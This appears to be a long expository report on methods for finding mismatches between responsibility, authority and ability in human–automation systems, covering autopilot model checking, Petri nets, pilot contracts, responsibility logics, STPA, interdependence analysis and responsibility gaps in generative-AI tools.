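Some repairs make a goal realizable only by relying on an assumption. Letier and van Lamsweerde describe an autopilot that has to enable reverse thrust when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The autopilot cannot observe this motion, but it can read pulses from a sensor on the wheels. A goal based on these pulses is realizable as long as the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway, which may be false if the aircraft aquaplanes on a wet runway. The operators at Three Mile Island relied on a similar substitute when they inferred the water level in the reactor from the level in another tank.

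The two researchers applied the method to the London Ambulance Service and to a train system, and reported that they could build large sets of goals significantly faster than before. This was their own impression, and they did not compare teams with and without the method. The method also does not help in choosing between alternative repairs.

### Searching every state of an autopilot

Even when realizability establishes that a suitable rule exists, an operator may not know which rule applies at a given moment, a common difficulty with machines that have several modes.

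Model checking can test whether a responsible operator is able to act. The analyst describes the machine as a set of states, with rules for moving between them, and does the same for what the operator believes and may do. A program then runs the two descriptions together through every sequence of events. If it reaches a forbidden state, it stops and prints the events that led there. In one kind of forbidden state, the operator has to act but sees the same display as when no action is needed. In another, the operator knows what to do but the command has no effect on the machine.

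Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, demonstrated this on an incident from a NASA simulator study with 22 airline crews. Air traffic control had told a crew to climb to and maintain 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function meant to level the aircraft off there. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched into a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture, which had now been triggered. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and with altitude capture disarmed, the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. The crew levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign of the change was that a small display window went blank.

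Rushby's model of the autopilot has two variables, the current mode and whether capture is armed. His model of the pilot has one, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off. This expectation begins when the pilot arms capture and ends when the aircraft reaches the altitude. The program searched for any state in which the expectation was wrong, and it produced this sequence.

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects to level off |
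|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb at set rate | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Climb at set rate | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the climb rate | Climb at set rate | No | Yes |

The search took 0.24 seconds on a computer of the time. Rushby then tried a repair that the researchers Leveson and Palmer had proposed after checking the design by hand. It kept capture armed until the aircraft reached the target altitude. The program found that choosing to hold the current altitude now disarmed capture, which the pilot would not expect. After Rushby corrected that, the program found that pressing the capture button a second time while the aircraft was levelling off would disarm capture but not stop the levelling off. He finally made the autopilot ignore the button in that phase, and the program found no further errors.

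The last repair achieves agreement by removing the pilot's ability to cancel the levelling off with the button alone. In the repaired model, the pilot has to choose another climb mode before pressing it. The program didn't report this because Rushby had used it to check only whether the pilot's expectations were correct. A team concerned with authority would have to add a separate condition that the pilot can always cancel.

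All of Rushby's models had only 7 to 14 states, while engineers who check computer hardware routinely search tens of millions. Rushby also already knew about the surprise he was looking for, and he wrote that he had no idea whether his rules matched the real autopilot. The two extra surprises are better evidence for the method because nobody had pointed him to them, but they concern a repaired design that may never have flown.

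He also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed. The program found many errors at first, and none after he added a light that showed the true setting and had the modelled pilot check it before every action. A real pilot would also have to check it every time. Rushby reports that Degani and Heymann described an autopilot in service whose displays did not let pilots accurately predict what some of their actions would do, however carefully they looked.

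*Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) models more of the surroundings. It checks a programmable device by combining separate models of the operator's mission, the operator's tasks, the interface, the automation and the environment.

### Three predicted conflicts and ten pilots

Few of these analyses end with a test on people. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais ran one for *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (2014), using an autopilot they had designed themselves.

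A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. The researchers used one token for the autopilot's actual state and another for the state the pilot would believe it was in, based on the pilot's own actions and the feedback the pilot had noticed. Both tokens move when the pilot changes a mode, but only the first moves when the autopilot changes a mode and the pilot doesn't notice. Any later move that needs both tokens in matching places is then blocked. The researchers therefore searched for blocked moves, which is easier than listing every way a pilot could be mistaken.

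They found three situations. Ten light-aircraft pilots then faced these situations in a flight simulator, where they had to stay close to the altitude or path air traffic control had given them.

| What the autopilot did | Pilots who met the situation | Pilots who dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Climbed instead of levelling off, to avoid flying too fast | 9 | 1 |
| Disconnected after briefly flying too fast | 10 | 7 |
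| Levelled off instead of descending, because it was close to its maximum speed | 9 | 1 |

The pilots knew that the experiment was about unexpected autopilot behaviour. During an hour of training beforehand, each had explained and recovered from all three situations. Even so, the eight who failed in the first situation said afterwards that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the wrong altitude. They had been busy entering instructions during the initial climb. In the third situation most pilots noticed something odd, but only one reported understanding it, and the rest thought the autopilot had broken down.

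The net did not distinguish between the three conflicts, but the pilots found the second one far easier. All ten noticed it because they were watching the altimeter as they approached their target altitude. The difference may come partly from workload or from the order of the situations, which was the same for every pilot.

The researchers had also decided in advance which changes a pilot would miss. The first change appeared on the display in red, but they judged the display poor and modelled the change as unseen, and most pilots did miss it. They made the same kind of judgement in the second situation, but every pilot noticed the change. The experiment included no mode changes classed as harmless in the net, so it can't show how well the net separates dangerous changes from safe ones. Pizziol and colleagues also state that the net may not reveal every conflict.

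Both models represent what the pilot knows but leave out most other aspects of ability and authority. *Toward a Petri Net Based Model to Control Conflicts of Autonomy* proposes a broader kind of net that records each party's competence, availability and prescription. Competence and availability are close to ability, and prescription appears closer to authority.

### Contracts for a pilot and a machine

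A large system has too many states to search all at once. Engineers therefore often write a contract for each component, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They can then prove a property of the whole system from the contracts alone and check separately that each component meets its contract.

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues wrote such contracts for a pilot as well as a machine. Their case study is an air taxi whose software acts as copilot, while the pilot has the final say. The aircraft has three position sensors, one of which uses a satellite signal. If tall buildings disturb that signal, the software detects that the sensor disagrees with the other two and alerts the pilot, who can agree or disagree that the sensor is unreliable.

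The pilot's part of the contract guarantees that the pilot will respond to every such message in the next time step. The software's part guarantees that it will keep using the same sensor unless the pilot agrees that the sensor is unreliable and a reliable one is available. From these and other guarantees, the researchers proved nine properties of the team. One is that the aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has just failed, or no other reliable sensor was available.

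The proof depends on the pilot's guarantee. If the pilot says nothing, the software has to keep using the bad sensor, and none of the three explanations applies. The proof also holds if the pilot rejects a correct warning, because the pilot has the authority to do so. It therefore guarantees that the pilot's decision takes effect, but not that the aircraft uses a good sensor.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also translated the copilot program into a form that a model checker could search, and ran 50 queries on it, some of which needed as many as 140 steps. The whole process uncovered nine errors. Five were in the design of the copilot program, two in the translation, one in the requirements for the software and one in the requirements for the pilot. That last error had the pilot choosing a landing site one time step too late.

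Some of the program's errors affected the pilot's authority directly. After an aborted landing, the program failed to respond when the pilot selected a new landing site. The written roles gave the pilot the final decision, but the program had no rule for acting on it. An analyst who compared only the lists of tasks and permissions would have missed this error.

The study also shows how a proof can mislead. At one stage, a variable with the wrong type made false properties pass. The researchers noticed because they had included properties that should fail. The copilot program also did not match its contract exactly, because the two groups of models were developed in parallel. As a result, some checks covered the intention of a requirement rather than its precise wording.

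A pilot cannot sign such a contract the way a software supplier can. The researchers suggest testing the pilot's guarantees in a simulator and enforcing some of them through the interface, for example by greying out the "abort landing" button when the aircraft isn't landing. The same tools can check whether the requirements on one component conflict. Such a check, applied to written procedures, might have caught the contradictions that Hirschhorn's nuclear workers faced.

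### Whether the operator could have prevented it

After an accident, people ask whether someone could have prevented it. Logicians have made that question precise enough for a computer to answer within a model. In alternating-time temporal logic, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. Under the definition in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019), a group is to blame for an outcome if the outcome happened and the group had a strategy to prevent it.

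This is too harsh on people who have incomplete information. Suppose one of two pipes is leaking, the display doesn't show which, and an operator has time to close only one valve. Closing the leaking pipe's valve would prevent the spill, so in hindsight the operator could have prevented it whichever pipe was leaking. But no instruction the operator could have followed works in both cases. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines responsibility by what agents know as well as by their strategies.

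Logics of this kind require an agent to act the same way in situations it cannot tell apart, but ability can still be read in two ways. On the objective reading, a strategy only has to work in the actual situation. If pipe A is leaking, an operator who does not know which pipe is leaking still counts as able to prevent the spill, because closing valve A would work. On the subjective reading, the strategy has to work in every situation the agent considers possible, so the same operator counts as unable. The subjective reading is closer to ability as Flemisch's group defined it, while the objective reading counts a lucky guess as ability.

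*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes degrees of fault. An agent is actively responsible if its choice forces the outcome, and passively responsible if a different choice would have prevented it. Passive responsibility is inexcusable if another choice would have prevented the outcome and was at least as good as the actual choice in every possible case.

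An operator who closes valve A when pipe B is leaking is passively responsible for the spill but has an excuse, because closing B would have been just as much of a gamble. If the designers add an emergency stop that works for both pipes, an operator who does the same thing no longer has that excuse.

De Giacomo and colleagues provide algorithms for attributing responsibility after an event and for anticipating it beforehand. Anticipation is more useful to designers because it shows what responsibility an agent could incur by making a certain choice. In the design without the emergency stop, every choice exposes the operator to passive responsibility for a spill. A designer who gets this result has found something close to Woods's double bind before the system is deployed.

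*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) calculates how much responsibility each agent has. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. Car 1 has a 20% chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and car 2 has a 60% chance. They crash only if neither stops. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

If both had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. To find car 1's responsibility, Mu and Najib ask how much its failure to brake raised that probability, first if car 2 brakes and then if it doesn't, and take the average:

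car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Car 1 has more responsibility because braking would have helped it more. The two figures add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that neither car could have removed. The calculation quantifies the principle that responsibility should follow ability and influence, but it measures causal responsibility, and Mu and Najib do not present it as a measure of moral blame. Their agents choose according to the current state of the model, so the calculation assumes that they know that state. An analyst who used it for the Tempe crash would have to avoid assuming that the operator knew the software was withholding the brakes.

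Several other recent results extend what analysts can compute:

- Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, combine probability, knowledge, time and strategic power in one logic and give an efficient procedure for checking it.
- *I Would If I Could* (2026) deals with agents whose available actions change. This would suit a car that withdraws a driving mode when its sensors degrade.
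- *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) examines group decisions for which no single agent is responsible. When everyone has perfect information, the only procedures that never leave such a gap are what the paper calls elected dictatorships. A company that spreads approval of an AI system's actions over a committee should therefore expect some outcomes for which no single member is responsible.

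The computation these checks need grows steeply with the size of the system. Engineers usually describe a system by its variables, and 100 yes-or-no variables give more than 10³⁰ states. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* that, for such compact descriptions, checking what agents with imperfect information can achieve is harder than an earlier result stated. In the worst case, checking time grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the description. On the subjective reading, this holds even for questions about a single step. Teams can still check small models, or large ones with a convenient structure, but they may not get an answer for every specification they write.

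### The operator inside the proof

Letier and van Lamsweerde call a goal a requirement if they assign it to the software being built, and an assumption if they assign it to a person. The ward software can sound an alarm, but it can't make the nurse come. The air-taxi contracts have the same weakness, and the researchers left for future work the case in which an overloaded pilot responds late or not at all.

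Boeing's assumption of "immediate and appropriate" pilot action in the 737 MAX was a guarantee of this kind. Engineers could have validly proved from it that the crew would recover, and the accidents would not have exposed any error in the proof's logic. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) warns that assumptions about how agents behave are often too ideal and that some are likely to fail occasionally. It proposes looking for obstacles to each goal and assumption while the team is still writing the requirements.

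A formal contract makes that search easier because it states the premise explicitly. A team can test "The pilot responds within one time step" once it has decided how many seconds a time step lasts. To test Boeing's phrase "immediate and appropriate", a team would first have had to specify a number of seconds, the acceptable actions and which other alarms were sounding.

Model checking cannot supply those numbers. Rushby acknowledged that his approach does not address whether an operator can recall the right mental model or has enough attention to spare. He recommended using it alongside trials with test pilots, who behave more like real users but can fly only a small fraction of the possible situations. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) paired model checking with a simulation of the kind used to predict pilots'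 workload.

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, used three methods to check a task in which a robot hands an object to a human co-worker. They searched a formal model of the handover, ran the robot's real code with a simulated person, and then tried the task with a real robot and real people. The formal model covered every case but left out physical detail. The experiments were realistic, but the researchers could run only a few. When the results differed, they looked for the mistake in the models and in the wording of the requirements, corrected it, and repeated the checks until all three results matched.

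## Finding mismatches through structured review by analysts

A structured review can begin early in a project, when a team may have only a sketch and a list of functions, whereas a model checker needs a formal description of the machine and its operator. In the review, a few analysts work through the design with a fixed set of questions and record the answers. Because the questions are fixed, the analysts also examine parts of the design that nobody was worried about. The answers come from the analysts' own knowledge, so another group might answer differently.

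### Drawing who controls what

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a problem of control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. In the first, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the states of the system that could lead to them. In the second, they draw a diagram of who controls what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up, and each controller has authority over whatever is directly below it. A controller can be a pilot, a computer, a company or a regulator.

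Next, the analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a needed command, or give one that is dangerous in the circumstances. It may also give the command at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, the analysts work out why a controller might do any of this.

Some mismatches appear as soon as the analysts draw the diagram. A party that can give a command but receives no feedback to help it choose has authority without ability. Another party may be responsible for an outcome and receive feedback about it, but have no command to respond with. That party lacks authority if a rule prevents it from acting, or ability if the control is missing. Two parties may also be able to send conflicting commands to the same component. Leveson and Thomas write that drawing the diagram can make such flaws "painfully obvious".

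The main example is an aircraft's wheel brakes. A computer called the brake system control unit applies the brakes automatically on landing and pulses them in a skid, and the crew supervises the computer. The table follows one of the crew's responsibilities through the analysis.

| Stage | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | What must the crew do? | Monitor the braking and, if the unit malfunctions, disable it and brake by hand |
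| Command | What must the crew be able to do for this? | Power off the unit and apply the brakes manually |
| Feedback | What must the crew know? | That the unit is malfunctioning, for example from a fault indication |
| Unsafe control action | How could the command go wrong? | The crew does not power off the unit when the brakes behave abnormally |
| Scenario | Why might that happen? | The fault indication appears, but the written procedure does not tell the crew to power off the unit |

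If the designers had provided no way to power off the unit, the analysts would find the omission at the second row. If there were a switch but no fault indication, they would find that at the third. Leveson and Thomas advise reviewers to check that the diagram includes every command and all the feedback that the responsibilities require. They make the feedback check optional early in a project, when the sensors may not be known yet. A team that skips it can still find missing feedback in the last step, where it is one of the listed reasons for an unsafe decision.

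The first three rows are close to a realizability check done by hand. The last row goes further, because the crew has the switch and the warning but follows an inadequate procedure. Analysts also consider feedback that arrives late, or that the crew misreads or ignores.

In STPA, analysts also have to list an unsafe command even when a person or a safeguard is supposed to catch it, since the safeguard may fail and the pilots may not react in time. Boeing's assumption about pilots would therefore not have justified leaving a false MCAS activation off the list. Analysts do not judge how likely each unsafe command is, but they can rank the commands by the losses they could cause.

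The diagram is a limited test of consistency. An arrow shows that the design includes a way to send a command or receive information, but not that the person has time to use it or that company rules allow it. In the handbook's example, the automatic braking is unsafe if it starts more than "TBD [to be determined] seconds" after touchdown. Using STPA, the team notices that it needs a deadline, but it has to find the number elsewhere.

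Responsibility also has a narrower meaning in STPA, where it is a task that some part of the system has to perform. The handbook assigns such tasks to the control unit and even to the brakes, which cannot be held accountable. To check consistency, a team would have to add the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator to the diagram, which the method allows, and then write down what each is accountable for.

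Once analysts have found a problem, they can reassign responsibility instead of adding another warning light. MIT's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* includes changes to responsibilities, commands and feedback among the possible solutions. Analysts following this approach start with a few broad scenarios and add detail only where they haven't yet found a solution.

### Rating who can do a task and who can help

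Interdependence analysis starts with differences in ability that an STPA diagram doesn't show, such as whether the person giving a command is an expert or a beginner. It is part of Coactive Design, a method for designing people and robots as a team. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) still uses Coactive Design as a basis for the screens operators use to program and supervise a robot.

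The analysts break a job into small tasks and list what each requires, such as seeing an object or deciding where to step. They choose one party to perform the task and rate its ability with a colour. They then rate how much each other party could help, and repeat the ratings with a different party performing the task.

| Colour | Party performing the task | Party supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
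| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability needed, but not enough | Has to supply what the performer lacks |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The team uses the ratings to decide which kinds of help to support and what each kind requires. The parties may need to observe something about each other or the surroundings, predict what the other will do, or direct the other's behaviour. Suppose a robot can steer around obstacles but can't always tell whether it could safely drive over one, and a remote operator can often tell from a picture. To help, the operator must be able to see the obstacle, count on the robot to ask before it proceeds, and give an answer that changes what the robot does. A handheld screen with a photograph and a yes-or-no question can meet all three needs.

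A team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each team operated a simulated humanoid robot remotely, over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The four rows below come from IHMC's analysis of picking up the hose, with the colours put into words.

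| Requirement | Robot | Operator | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Cannot | Can do it easily from the video | Let the operator mark the hose's position in a 3D model that the robot also used |
| Place each footstep | Has to do it | Can contribute little because of the delay | Put a lot of work into making the walking software reliable |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable, but can improve the robot's attempt | Showed the planned arm position and let the operator adjust it |
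| Verify the grasp | Cannot | Can, with a view from the right angle | Added a view of the 3D model from any side |

The row on verifying the grasp explains a failure during development. The team recorded the movements of a successful grasp and had the robot replay them without stopping. This often failed because the robot could not check its own grasp and the operator had no chance to check it during the replay. The team then let the operator preview each movement and play the recording one step at a time. The operator could notice a mistake, but correcting it meant abandoning the attempt and recording a new sequence. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

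In all three versions, the operator needed the grasp to succeed. The first gave the operator neither the information nor the means to help, the second gave only the information, and the third gave both. During the contest, half of the 50 recorded sequences in the hose task ran without intervention. Eight failed despite the operator's help, and the team recovered from all eight.

The analysis made the problem easy to explain, but the team changed its design only after repeated failures, so recording a mismatch in a table doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

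IHMC won the contest with 52 of a possible 60 points, 13 more than the runner-up. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because the team may have had better engineers or software, and nobody had the same team prepare both with and without the method.

To check consistency, analysts would need to add a column for responsibility. The robot fell 12 times in the contest. If the organisers had held operators responsible for falls, the footstep row would have shown responsibility without ability, because the delay kept the operator from helping the robot balance. Analysts would also need a column for permission, because in Coactive Design, being able to direct a robot means having a way to influence it, which is different from being allowed to.

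The ratings also need dates, because they depend on the design at the time. The IHMC team could not rate its operator as able to see the hose until the team had built a video display, and a later design change could make that rating wrong.

### Looking up responsibility gaps

Software built on generative AI, which produces text or other material instead of following fixed rules, raises these problems in offices as well as in vehicles and plants. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method with ready-made tables of likely problems.

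The analyst first rates the system as high or low on control and transparency, which gives four possible patterns. Control is high if people can intervene often, and transparency is high if they can see how the system reached its output.

| | High transparency | Low transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **High control** | Co-generation, such as an interactive writing assistant | Blind steering, in which people intervene often without seeing the reasoning |
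| **Low control** | Review and approve, in which people check an understandable result afterwards | Autonomous generation, in which the system runs with little intervention or explanation |

The analyst then classifies the people by their authority and by how they interact with the system. Mao and colleagues describe five common roles: operator, reviewer, coordinator, maintainer and auditor. Combining the patterns with the roles gives 20 pairings, and a table lists a possible responsibility gap for each. Several of these gaps correspond to mismatches between responsibility, authority and ability. Finally, the analyst writes requirements to close the gaps, using an established method such as goal-oriented requirements engineering.

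| Pattern and role | Gap named by Mao and colleagues | Closest mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Blind steering, operator | Intervenes without understanding the model's reasoning | Authority without ability |
| Review and approve, operator | Is accountable for outcomes but lacks the authority to influence the system | Responsibility without authority |
| Autonomous generation, reviewer | Formally approves results without the authority to modify them | Responsibility without authority |
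| Autonomous generation, coordinator | Shares responsibility with others, and nobody clearly accepts it | A task for which nobody is responsible |

The last of these is useful because the inequalities, which set only upper limits, do not catch it.

Mao and colleagues demonstrate the method on an assistant that reviews contracts for a law firm. It examines each clause, flags risks and suggests revisions. A paralegal approves or modifies the suggestions, and a senior lawyer oversees the process. The system counts as autonomous generation because people can rarely intervene while it works and can't easily trace its suggestions to a law or precedent. The paralegal counts as a reviewer and the senior lawyer as a coordinator.

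The analysis leads to four requirements. The assistant must show its sources, a confidence indicator and a short explanation for each suggestion, and it must keep detailed logs. The paralegal must verify that adequate evidence supports each change before approving it. The senior lawyer must audit the logs periodically.

The example also shows how a lookup table can mislead. According to the table, a reviewer of autonomous output has no authority to modify it, but this paralegal may modify every suggestion. Mao and colleagues instead identify a lack of ability, because the paralegal can't see enough evidence to judge the suggestions. An analyst who relied on the table alone might have recommended adding an edit button, which the paralegal already had.

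Analysts can also add factors such as expertise and workload, but these are optional, and Mao and colleagues leave them blank for both people in the example. The analysis therefore omits both the difference in legal knowledge between the paralegal and the senior lawyer and the time it takes to check a clause. The requirement for the paralegal adds a duty, but none of the four requirements provides time for it.

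All 20 pairings in the table contain a gap. The table is therefore a good source of questions, but a team can't use it to conclude that a design has no mismatch.

### A trial with 24 participants

Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 volunteers from Hong Kong, mainland China, Japan and Australia. Seventeen were computer science students, and the others were three software engineers, two quantitative analysts and two early-career researchers. None had used the method before.

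Each participant analysed two descriptions of hospital software. In one, a doctor and an AI assistant work out a treatment plan together. In the other, an AI system writes and sends follow-up messages to discharged patients, and staff only occasionally check them. For one description, participants used ordinary goal-oriented requirements engineering, in which they identified goals, refined them, assigned them to people or software, looked for obstacles and wrote requirements. For the other, they first analysed the system pattern, the roles and the responsibility gaps, then followed the same five steps. Half of the participants had the descriptions swapped between the two methods.

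Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed that the new method was better, on a scale from 1 to 5 with 3 as neutral. Two experts also scored the documents from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Quality | Participants' agreement that the new method was better | Experts' score, ordinary method | Experts' score, new method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.33 | 3.63 | 3.67 | +0.04 |
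| Consistency (freedom from contradiction) | 4.04 | 3.67 | 4.46 | +0.79 |
| Process traceability (the reasoning is easy to follow) | 4.08 | 3.79 | 3.71 | −0.08 |
| Feasibility | 3.63 | 3.75 | 3.96 | +0.21 |
| Representational traceability (the document links its parts) | 4.46 | 3.67 | 4.46 | +0.79 |
| Conformance (the document follows the expected structure) | 4.17 | 4.21 | 4.58 | +0.38 |
| Overall | 4.33 | 3.71 | 3.88 | +0.17 |

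The experts scored the new method higher on six of the seven items. The exception was process traceability, although participants thought it had improved. Mao and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the new steps in their thinking without writing them all down.

Completeness is the item most relevant to finding more mismatches, and it barely changed. With 24 documents per method, a difference of 0.04 is equivalent to one document scoring one point higher. The large gains were in freedom from contradiction and in links between the parts of the document. Those links are partly a product of the method, since its tables require analysts to record them. The trial therefore supports the claim that the method produces more consistent and better linked documents, but it gives little evidence that analysts find more mismatches.

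A more direct test would have used a design with known mismatches and counted how many each participant found and how many false alarms each raised. False alarms matter here because the method's table lists a gap in every pairing.

Mao and colleagues write that they balanced the order of the tasks, but in their step-by-step procedure everyone used the ordinary method first and the new one second. Participants had therefore already practised the five shared steps when they tried the new method, and they may also have been more tired. The trial can't separate these effects from the effect of the new method.

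The participants' ratings were significantly above neutral on every item. But they knew which method was which, and every statement they rated described the new one as better. Some commented that the new method was hard to learn, and one complained that it took too long, although the average time participants recorded rose only from about 29 to about 31 minutes.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was mostly students and that they have not tried the method on a real industrial project. They also note that an organisation can document responsibilities clearly and still shift liability for AI errors onto the people it names as reviewers.

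### Marking decisions and their consequences

Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, propose adding responsibility to cognitive work analysis, a group of methods for describing a workplace at several levels, from its physical equipment to the values it is meant to serve. They would mark the description with decision points, where a person or machine has a choice of actions, and responsibility points, where that person or machine identifies the consequences of its decisions.

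Distinguishing the point where a choice is made from the point where its consequences are identified is useful when the two occur in different places. In the hospital that sends automated follow-up messages, for example, the software decides what to tell each patient. Staff may learn that a medication instruction was wrong only if they happen to review that message. An analyst who marked both points would see that the choice comes first and that nobody on the staff identifies the consequences of most messages. The designers could then require a check before sending, at least for messages about medication.

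Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026) apply this kind of analysis to road maintenance in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*. They argue that introducing an AI system means redesigning the surrounding work to include human oversight. If an AI system schedules the maintenance, traffic managers might add that area to their job, or highway engineers might need a new role confirming the schedule. Either change could require more coordination with other staff.

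This shows monitoring as a job that somebody has to staff. In a function allocation table, the same change might appear only as one row with different names under "executes" and "responsible". But neither proposal has a rule for deciding whether the traffic managers have enough time for the extra work, so an analyst could assign them the oversight and create a new mismatch.

The people who build a system can also have responsibilities. *What's my role?* (2024) models the responsibilities for developing and operating an AI predictor together, so that analysts can search the whole model for problems. An analyst who modelled only the users would not notice, for example, that users had to report errors to developers but no developer had to act on the reports.

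### Whether two teams would find the same problems

Suppose two teams review the contract assistant after its makers have added links to its sources. One team rates transparency high because of the links, so it classifies the system as "review and approve". The other team rates transparency low because it still can't see how the assistant gets from a source to a suggestion. The two teams then look up different gaps for the paralegal and may write different requirements.

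Mao and colleagues saw early signs of this in their trial. Some participants took transparency to mean that the reasoning could be traced, while others took it to mean that the output was understandable or that people's decisions were visible. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which even experienced engineers differed in how they identified, classified and prioritised requirements. They recommend standard checklists, benchmark cases and reviews that include developers, auditors and users.

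In their trial, two experts scored every document separately, then discussed the scores that differed and settled on a common one. The separate scores could have provided a small measure of how closely the experts agreed before discussion, but Mao and colleagues report only the agreed scores.

In STPA, analysts have more room to disagree at some steps than at others. Every team checks for the same four kinds of unsafe command, which should make their lists more similar. The search for causes is more open. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) aims to give more guidance to new practitioners who may get stuck at this step, and to provide a way to review whether a set of scenarios is complete. Those aims suggest that results at this step have depended on the analyst's experience, although they don't show how much.

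Leveson and Thomas argue that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. A team that draws a command as feedback won't ask what happens when the command is missing, but it will later find the same scenario by asking what happens when the feedback is missing. This argument is good for hazards but less reassuring for authority. The diagram's arrows and vertical order show who may instruct whom, so two teams that draw them differently could identify the same danger and still disagree about who is allowed to stop it.

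Interdependence analysis has a similar weakness in its colour ratings. A performer with "less than perfect reliability" is yellow, but hardly any person or machine is perfectly reliable. Unless a team sets a threshold, such as 99 successes in 100 attempts, analysts may disagree on whether a performer is green or yellow.

Agreement between teams would not prove that a review method works, because two teams from the same company may share a mistaken belief about how quickly operators react. A useful study would measure both whether independent teams agree and whether they find problems that others have already confirmed.

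### How the methods compare

Published comparisons mostly set STPA against older hazard analyses. Kim reports in *STPA to Subsea* that when the Japanese space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft, the analysis found everything the older fault tree analysis had, as well as additional problems with software, design and interactions between parts. Fault tree analysts start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, so they can more easily overlook cases where every part works as specified but the operator lacks a piece of information.

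Kim also describes a US missile-defence system that had already been through standard hazard analyses. Two people then applied STPA for three months and found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months. This is an impressive result for a small team, but they may have succeeded partly because they were new to the system. To isolate the effect of STPA, another team would have had to review the same system for the same time using a different method.

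A blind trial can also reduce the influence of hindsight, because analysts who don't know what went wrong can't steer their analysis towards it. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists one in which EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, tested which of several methods could identify an accident involving a high-pressure coolant injection system. A similar trial for consistency could give analysts the design documents of a system with a known mismatch, but not the accident report.

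Each of these methods would lead an analyst to examine different aspects of the contract assistant. An analyst using STPA would draw the paralegal's commands to approve and modify, then ask what information the paralegal needs to choose between them. One using interdependence analysis would rate the paralegal and the senior lawyer separately on judging a liability clause. If the paralegal is less reliable, the design should include an easy way to pass the clause to the senior lawyer. The tables from Mao and colleagues would be the fastest way to turn the two job descriptions into written requirements. An analyst marking decision and responsibility points would ask who learns, months later, that an approved clause was bad.

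A firm could combine all four methods with little more than a description of the work and a few people who know it well. It would still not know how many clauses a paralegal can properly check in an hour. To find out, someone would have to give paralegals a stack of contracts, some with planted errors, and count how many errors they catch.

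## Measuring whether people can carry the responsibility assigned to them

A firm can measure its paralegals' ability directly by planting errors in contracts and counting how many they catch, but only once it has something for them to review. Before then, a team can estimate how much difference people will make if it knows roughly how accurate the machine will be and how accurate people are without it.

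### The share of the outcome a person decides

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a measure of that difference in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Imagine an observer who can see everything the machine has measured, concluded and recommended, and who tries to predict what will actually be done. If the prediction is always right, the human changes nothing. Any uncertainty that remains comes from the human, and the measure expresses it as a share of the total uncertainty:

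Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

- Z is the action finally carried out.
- Y₁ to Yₘ are the m features of the situation as the machine measured them.
- Yₐ is the machine's analysis, meaning the probability it gives to each possible state of its surroundings.
- Yₛ is the action the machine selects.
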